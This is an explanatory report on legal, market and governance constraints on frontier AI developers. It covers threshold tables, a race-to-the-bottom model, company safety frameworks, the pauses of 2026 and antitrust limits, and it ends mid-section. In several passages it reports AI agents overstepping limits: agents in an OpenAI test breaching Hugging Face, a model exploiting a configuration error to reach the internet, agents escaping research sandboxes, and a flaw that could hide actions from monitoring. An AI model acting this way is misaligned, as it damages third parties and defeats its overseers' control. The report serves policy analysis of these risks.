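# Constraining the companies that build and deploy advanced AI to reduce catastrophic risk

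## Who would be constrained, and at which points

Constraints on AI companies are the laws, contracts, market pressures and internal rules that limit who may build or release the most capable AI models, and who may use them and on what terms. The debate took its present shape in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI argued openly that year for licensing powerful models and that the European Union hurried to fit generative AI into its AI Act. California and New York each enacted a law on the most powerful models in 2025, and Illinois lawmakers approved one in 2026. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, though several bills were before it.

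Few companies would be constrained. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted five to ten American firms at the leading edge, where a single system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

A developer is a company that trains an AI model or controls its training. A deployer uses a model or offers it to others, whether or not it trained the model. OpenAI is both, while a bank that uses an OpenAI model to answer its customers is only a deployer. The California and New York laws place duties only on developers.

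A frontier model is a general-purpose model near the limit of current capability. Lawmakers have no agreed test of capability, so most rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, which most state bills took from President Biden's 2023 executive order.

For catastrophic risk, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a fair guide to how American bills draft the term. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to come about by one of these routes:

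- the model gives help that is not publicly available to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader and includes the death of one person, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to the environment.

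Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, observes that the incidents AI laboratories have recently disclosed involved neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. Because no disaster on that scale has happened yet, the case for any of these constraints rests on forecasts, near misses and analogies with other dangerous industries.

### Where a constraint can act

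A government can step in at each of several stages before a model can hurt anyone outside the company. The earliest is when a company buys chips or rents computing time. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were. The next stage is training. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model of the required size.

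A developer can use a newly trained model internally, to write software or run experiments, for weeks or months before any customer sees it. The FRONTIER Act also applies at this stage. It requires a large developer's published safety framework (its plan for testing models and choosing safeguards) to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it.

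At the release stage, the White House's Executive Order 14409 invites companies to hand over models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before a planned launch. The arrangement is voluntary, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. After release, a government can still limit who gets access. In June 2026 the federal government abruptly issued an export-control directive that, by CSIS's account, cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. If harm occurs, companies can face lawsuits, damages and fines.

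Lawyers call rules that act before harm *ex ante* and rules that act after it *ex post*. SB 1047 included both kinds. It would have required developers to submit safety plans, and it would also have imposed a duty of reasonable care and let the state's attorney general sue for damages when a breach of that duty led to mass casualties or very large losses. *Ex post* rules spare officials from having to predict which models are dangerous, and they put little burden on developers whose models never hurt anyone. But no company can pay for a harm larger than everything it owns, and damages cannot undo deaths. *Ex ante* rules can prevent the harm, but they require officials to decide on thin evidence what is dangerous, and they burden many models that would have been harmless.

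Incident reporting falls in between, because a reportable incident could happen well before anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act's list of "critical safety incidents" includes the theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), loss of control of a model, and deception by a model against its developer's monitoring that materially raises catastrophic risk.

### A breach before release

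In July 2026, a large group of AI agents taking part in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks without constant human supervision. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its own account the following month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The breach began with a model OpenAI had not released, so a duty to publish test results alongside a new product, or to get approval before selling one, would not yet have meaningfully constrained the company.

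The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, would probably not cover the breach that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) compares the bill's terms with the facts. The bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave). The breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI offered to nobody.

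The FRONTIER Act comes closer. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and it lists loss of control as a reportable incident, with no exception for tests. It is unclear whether a court would call it loss of control when agents that a company had told to hack went on to hack the wrong target. One breach with no casualties is also weak evidence of how often danger will arise before release. But it shows that a model can damage an outside company while its developer is still testing it, and a rule that applies only from launch will not cover that damage.

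### Covering the model, the company or the use

A law also has to specify whom it binds. It can cover models above a technical threshold, companies above a certain size, or particular uses of AI such as lending and hiring. Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, argue for basing coverage on the company.

They argue against model-based rules on the grounds that training compute no longer tracks danger well. Shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more computing power for that reasoning. A count of training operations doesn't include this computation. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

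It is hard to define which computing counts toward a model's total. Lawmakers have to decide whether to include the computing that generates artificial training data, and whether to count a failed run twice if it restarts from an earlier checkpoint. They also have to decide whether a model trained below the threshold is covered if its developer used a more efficient design discovered by a covered model. The FRONTIER Act settles part of this by adding fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to the original run, but its definition does not mention artificial data or abandoned runs. Each gap gives a company some room to keep its total just under the threshold.

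Some risks arise from how a developer runs its business or from several models working together. A developer may guard an important algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, hire a saboteur, or quietly scrap the committee that was supposed to catch such problems. It may run hundreds of small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with one highly capable agent that knows nothing about dangerous biology and a weaker model that knows about it. Either might be tolerable alone, but testing them separately would miss what they could do together.

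Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules work less well. If training has left a model inclined to deceive people, they argue, the bank or hospital that rents it has little chance of noticing and may itself be the victim. Such rules can also apply very broadly. Texas's HB 1709, which was under serious consideration until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, credit or services. Read literally, they argue, the bill might have made a business write an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. This example shows the risk of loose drafting, but it doesn't count against a narrow rule about, say, AI in a laboratory that makes DNA to order.

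One proposal would cover any company that spends more than, for illustration, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, and would regulate the company's conduct as a whole. Financial law similarly regulates the bank, because a failure inside it can make a safe account risky overnight. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because the pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

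One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already look through such arrangements, and that a split would be easy to notice in such a small industry. The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem by combining a developer's revenue and spending with those of its affiliates.

They have much less to offer on the spread of dangerous capabilities to companies behind the frontier. If a small firm can train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders will not cover it, and they concede that they have no "very good answer" beyond hardening society against attack. Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. He was objecting to a rule based on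 the cost of models, but his objection applies at least as strongly to a rule based on how much companies spend.

The argument for company-based rules is therefore much stronger on what the duties should contain than on what should trigger them. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly concede this when they call a law that combines a compute trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. American legislators have mostly taken this approach.

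### The thresholds compared

California's SB 53 set the pattern with two thresholds: a model above 10^26 operations and a developer with at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act and a pending Massachusetts bill adopted both thresholds. So did Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it unfixable (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A federal discussion draft of June 2026 also used $500 million (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definitions largely aligned with those in recent state laws, among which it counts Illinois's SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, departed from this pattern, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*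 (2026) proposed a lower compute threshold.

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | At least $500 million revenue in the previous year | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Future of Privacy Forum |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for full duties; officials can designate smaller models | None | CSIS |
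| Michigan H.B. 4668 (pending) | Over $5 million of computing | Over $100 million of computing on models in 12 months | CSIS |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | FRONTIER Act |
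| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | Broadband Breakfast |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Anthropic |

A law with a threshold of 10^25 reaches many more models than one with a threshold of 10^26. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because these are outside estimates and omit models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate. Still, the EU's full duties would apply to the whole group, and SB 53 to a handful at most.

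Anthropic joins the company tests with "or", so a laboratory that spends heavily and sells nothing is still covered. The FRONTIER Act joins them with "and". Under that rule, a company that raised $20 billion, spent all of it on training and earned $40 million over three years would be a frontier developer, but neither large nor very large. A laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use fits that description fairly well.

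Anthropic has since turned its framework into a draft bill and shown it privately to members of Congress. Baker Botts describes the bill's coverage by referring to the June thresholds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates attacked the draft, mainly because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised changes. For now, the published framework is the more reliable guide to what Anthropic proposes.

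### One company under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, has taken in $8 billion of revenue and spent $6 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It passes both tests for a large developer. It is not a very large developer, because the bill requires both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending for that tier, and the company meets only the revenue requirement.

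The company must therefore write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it has done so. It does not need the further assessment that the bill requires of very large developers, in which an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government, judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The company could therefore pass its audit with a weak framework, provided it followed that framework.

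A company's tier can change from month to month, since the bill requires the totals to be recalculated on the first day of each month. If the company spread the $6 billion evenly, it spent about $167 million a month. If it then triples its spending to $500 million a month, the 36-month total grows by $333 million each month, because $500 million is added and $167 million drops out. After twelve months the total reaches $10 billion and the company moves up a tier. Until then, nobody would be obliged to judge its safeguards, despite the faster spending. Six billion dollars would also pay for several frontier models at the costs Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, so the upper threshold separates companies by scale much more than by what their models can do.

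These numbers may change. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan released a summary of a rewrite on 19 November. In its best-known change, the bill would no longer preempt (override) state laws that are more protective than it is. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that no new text had appeared by the end of November.

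### Capable models below the line

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to build capable models with less compute. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, giving it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American legislators with R1, which CSIS describes as a distilled model with a purported cost of only $6 million, though the experiments behind it seem to have cost far more. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models whose computing cost reached $5 million, but the final text does not. CSIS thinks the legislators probably realized that other techniques would also produce small, powerful models, which a clause about distillation would not cover.

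On a plain reading of the FRONTIER Act, the operations used to train a large model do not count towards the total for a small model trained from scratch on its outputs. A covered developer's framework has to apply to each of its frontier models, so a distilled model below 10^26 operations could fall outside the framework even if the same company made both models. A second company that only distilled models might not count as a frontier developer.

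General gains in efficiency have the same effect more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today and that better methods halve the requirement every year. After one year it takes 1.5 × 10^26, still above the legal threshold. After two it takes 0.75 × 10^26, and anyone can train a model with that ability without triggering the law. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 appeared, which suggests that real requirements can fall quickly. How fast openly published models catch up is a separate question that matters mostly for limits on users.

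The FRONTIER Act lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also says "increase". At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. The bill requires the official to set them to cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are the main reason one might want a lower compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

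There is a decent argument for the power to raise the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will pass 10^26, and reviewing them could use up a small government office's few experts' time. But the same threshold can be too low to exclude routine models and too high to catch a dangerous model that needs less compute, and moving it in either direction can't fix both problems.

Some drafters have looked for ways to cover dangerous models that fall below a compute threshold. The EU's AI Office can designate an individual model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, which triggers the full duties. California considered a slower process for SB 53, in which the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers and then waited for the legislature to act, but abandoned it. Anthropic wants an agency to review the coverage criteria at least once a year, and it accepts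 that a capability test may have to supplement the compute threshold as dangerous models come to need less compute. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would base coverage on capability from the outset. That approach is subject to Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law. The European method weakens that incentive because an official decides, but the official first has to find out that the model exists and what it can do.

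## Company incentives and the limits companies set themselves

A company that releases a risky model keeps the profit if all goes well, but other people bear any part of a disaster's cost that the company cannot pay. Suppose a release would earn $10 billion and carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, five times the gain. But a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion and the release still looks worthwhile to it.

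Competition also discourages caution. Testing takes time, and a cautious company may lose customers, researchers and investors to a faster one. It may also suspect that its caution protects nobody if a rival goes ahead with a similar model. Standard investment theory holds that a competitor should wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a large prize for coming first, and in its model the players race as if there were no danger, however large the catastrophe would be.

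### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical version of this argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams, here called companies, compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each company has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each company chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
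3. Each company's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A company values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the company doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

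Suppose two companies have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know these numbers, and enmity is 1. The weaker company gets nothing from its rival's success, so it will cut its precautions almost to zero if that lets it win. With no precautions, it would score 0.5. The stronger company has to match that score, so its safety level can be at most 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

With half the enmity, the stronger company can raise its safety level to 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. The weaker company could still win by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, but it would then have less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the stronger company win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, an expected value of 0.3. It gains nothing by racing, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

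Companies may know less than this. Suppose that no company knows how capable any of them is, including itself. A company that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its own victory also becomes more dangerous by ε, and with *n* companies it wins one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, each company chooses complete safety. If there are two companies and μ and *e* are both 1, each chooses a safety level of one half.

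The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Companies | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Adding companies usually increases it, except when each company knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high μ). In that case, only weak companies take risks, and a weak company rarely beats many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two companies to 1.3% with five.

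In this model, the race is also safest when no company knows how capable any company is, including itself. This suggests that laws requiring companies to publish what their models can do might make a race more dangerous. But the model doesn't include a government, which would need some of the same information to set or enforce rules.

### What the results depend on

The argument depends on the subtraction in step 3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that precautions can also help a company compete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits choose the company with better safety practices and its rivals then copy those practices. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in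 it. If he is right, some precautions add to a company's score. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every company equally. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk instead falls on the developer that skipped precautions, which gives each developer a much stronger reason to be careful. Actual disasters could be of either kind. A lawsuit after a cyberattack would mostly hurt the company responsible, whereas an engineered pandemic would hurt everyone.

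The race also happens only once and has one winner. Nobody can learn from a near miss, although OpenAI changed its precautions after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Enmity is hard to estimate because its scale depends on how bad the disaster would be. If a disaster means that everyone dies, losing to a competitor is trivial by comparison, so *e* ought to be close to zero and the companies ought to be careful. On this reasoning, a worse disaster makes the race safer, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* found the opposite. However, a company may regard some rivals' success as nearly intolerable. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which implies a high value of *e* towards at least those competitors.

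The race model is therefore reasonably useful for identifying which changes would help, but it is a poor guide to how likely a disaster is. Judging whether real companies will hold back when doing so puts them at a disadvantage requires looking at how they have behaved.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to stop

The main limit companies have set themselves is the safety framework. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found twelve companies that had published one. In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability as a threshold, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for that ability during development. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must guard the weights better against theft and make it harder for customers to misuse the model.

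OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The "Critical" level is relevant to harm before release, as in the Hugging Face breach.

In the same comparison, nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting a release but not development. Each company wrote its own thresholds, and generally it also runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

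Anthropic was one of the eight until February 2026. Under its old policy, once past a certain threshold, the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this rule a binary trigger. The new version drops it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

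Anthropic's stated reason is close to the race model. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument has some merit, since a lone pause removes only one company's models from the total risk. But the exception has the same weakness, because if every company adopted it, the first to release a dangerous model would free all the others to build one.

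In place of the trigger, the company promised a published roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports that outsiders would review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one such goal. In February the company gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026. The work is useful, but missing the deadline would not have obliged the company to stop anything.

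The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the older policy with pushing OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law. He also thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise. But he objects that people had relied on that promise, and that breaking it makes the next agreement harder to reach, whether between companies or with governments. This matters because the race model's remedy is for rivals to trust each other enough to slow down, and they will be less likely to trust a new pledge from a company that has withdrawn an earlier one.

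### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons, the breach and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking ability. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and, according to its post *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI estimated that, among the new controls, monitoring alone added 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored.

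In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

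Outsiders can confirm only some of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the groups had not verified the patches.

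In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic may extend the delay if its safety work is not far enough along. More than 100 technical employees are moving from the teams that build models to alignment, security and monitoring. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited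 internal use of one model until it had done more tests. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all".

The companies lost money and time by making these decisions, so competition doesn't rule out all restraint. Anthropic's delay is the most impressive, because the company acted without an accident forcing it to, nine months after it had dropped its pledge to stop. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay.

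The pauses are also short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. Each began after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI itself decided when to restart. Anthropic's pause will last at least six weeks. None of these pauses has tested whether a company would keep waiting while a rival took a clear lead.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every developer. He calls the shorter wait an experiment and a first step, but the gap is what one would expect from a company that will accept a long wait only if its rivals have to wait too. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

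### Who can overrule whom

Some companies have tried to build restraint into their ownership. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, a legal form whose directors must consider the public as well as shareholders. The board decides how to weigh these interests and what to report about the harm the company causes, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) explains. Directors can therefore defend a costly delay as part of their duty, but the form doesn't require them to order one.

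OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Since October 2025 a non-profit foundation has owned about a quarter of the business. Bracy (2026), a critic of the restructuring, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special Class N share lets the foundation control the company's board even if it sells that stake. The foundation can therefore formally overrule the investors, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by campaigners, found that only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also oversee the business. One of the two is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

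State officials provide an outside check. California's attorney general negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring for months and claims to have won concessions that put safety first (California Attorney General's Office, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*). Delaware's justice department, which also approved the plan, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year later (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

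Anthropic instead splits control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to appoint directors who would. On general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders who agree can outvote all the public shareholders combined.

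This protects the company well from investors who want it to move faster, but much less from founders who want the same thing. The trust could restrain the founders only if it learned of a danger in time and was willing to replace directors over it. The board has a safety and risk committee of two directors from outside the company. The board's nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the exemption from the usual stock exchange rules that allows this.

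OpenAI's history shows how weak a formal power may be in practice. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Critics usually say that such guardians will do too little, because they gain nothing by upsetting founders and staff. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, which summarizes a research paper and was written by the same researchers, argues that guardians may also do too much and defeat their own purpose. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker, announced that they would end sales by its Israeli licensee. Unilever, the parent company, responded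 by giving the licensee a permanent right to sell there. The summary argues that this risk explains why Anthropic's designers included a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors remove the trust's guardians. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, the other investors could not use the switch without them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of 308 words. It contains four commitments, which the National Law Review sets out:

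- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things, though the accord has no rules on the auditor's independence;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

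The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, no supervising agency, and no procedure for the committee to follow if an auditor finds something serious. No signatory promised to stop training or withhold a model. A former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden did include specific guidelines for tests.

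After a meeting on 3 December, the White House gave dates for the commitments. It said the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The FTC might be able to enforce some of this. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, relays the argument that a public promise gives the commission grounds to act against a company that breaks it. The commission polices deceptive business practices, and under its 1983 policy statement it looks for claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that matter to their choices. It would be fairly easy to make a case against a company that announced an external audit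 and never hired an auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", particularly as the accord does not require anyone to publish the audits.

Even a strong case would come late and achieve little at first. For a first deception offence, the commission can usually obtain an order about future conduct but not a fine. Enforcement also depends on the commission's willingness to act. It opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others in September, but its chairman now sits on a presidential task force meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Cato adds that a new laboratory that never signed would have broken no promise, and that the executive could abuse unclear sanctions.

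### Agreeing to slow down together

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that companies could escape the race by building trust, merging, or agreeing to take more precautions than competition allows. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. A pact between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic not to train larger models for six months would closely resemble such a deal.

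An agreement between AI companies to pause development may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. A court might be more willing to accept a short pause in response to a risk of mass deaths, but companies could not count on that.

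A company can still pause alone, as Anthropic did. Companies can also call publicly for a slowdown, as Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did a few hours after Amodei's announcement. Such statements could become evidence, though, if someone later alleged a secret deal. Companies can write technical safety standards together, which courts treat more leniently, and the accord commits its signatories to meet regularly for that purpose. A group can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit.

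Companies can lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, because *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) largely protects joint petitions to government from antitrust claims. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on every developer, each could wait without making a deal with its rivals or fearing that they were continuing to work.

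## Published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection

Safety frameworks began as promises that a company could rewrite or ignore. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own, but the state does not decide how safe a model must be. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

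Disclosure can reduce risk by letting people compare what a company does with what it said it would do. Suppose a developer publishes a promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons before its staff use the model widely. An engineer who sees the company skip the test can report a specific breach. The attorney general can sue over it, and investors can ask the directors why it happened. Without the promise, the engineer could only complain that the company was careless, which is much harder to prove. The company knows this, so it has a reason to run the test. But this works only if the promise is specific enough for people to tell when it has been broken, and someone outside the company learns of the breach.

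### One developer under SB 53

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue finishes training a frontier model in March, uses it internally all spring and releases it in June. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the full text, sets out what the company must do:

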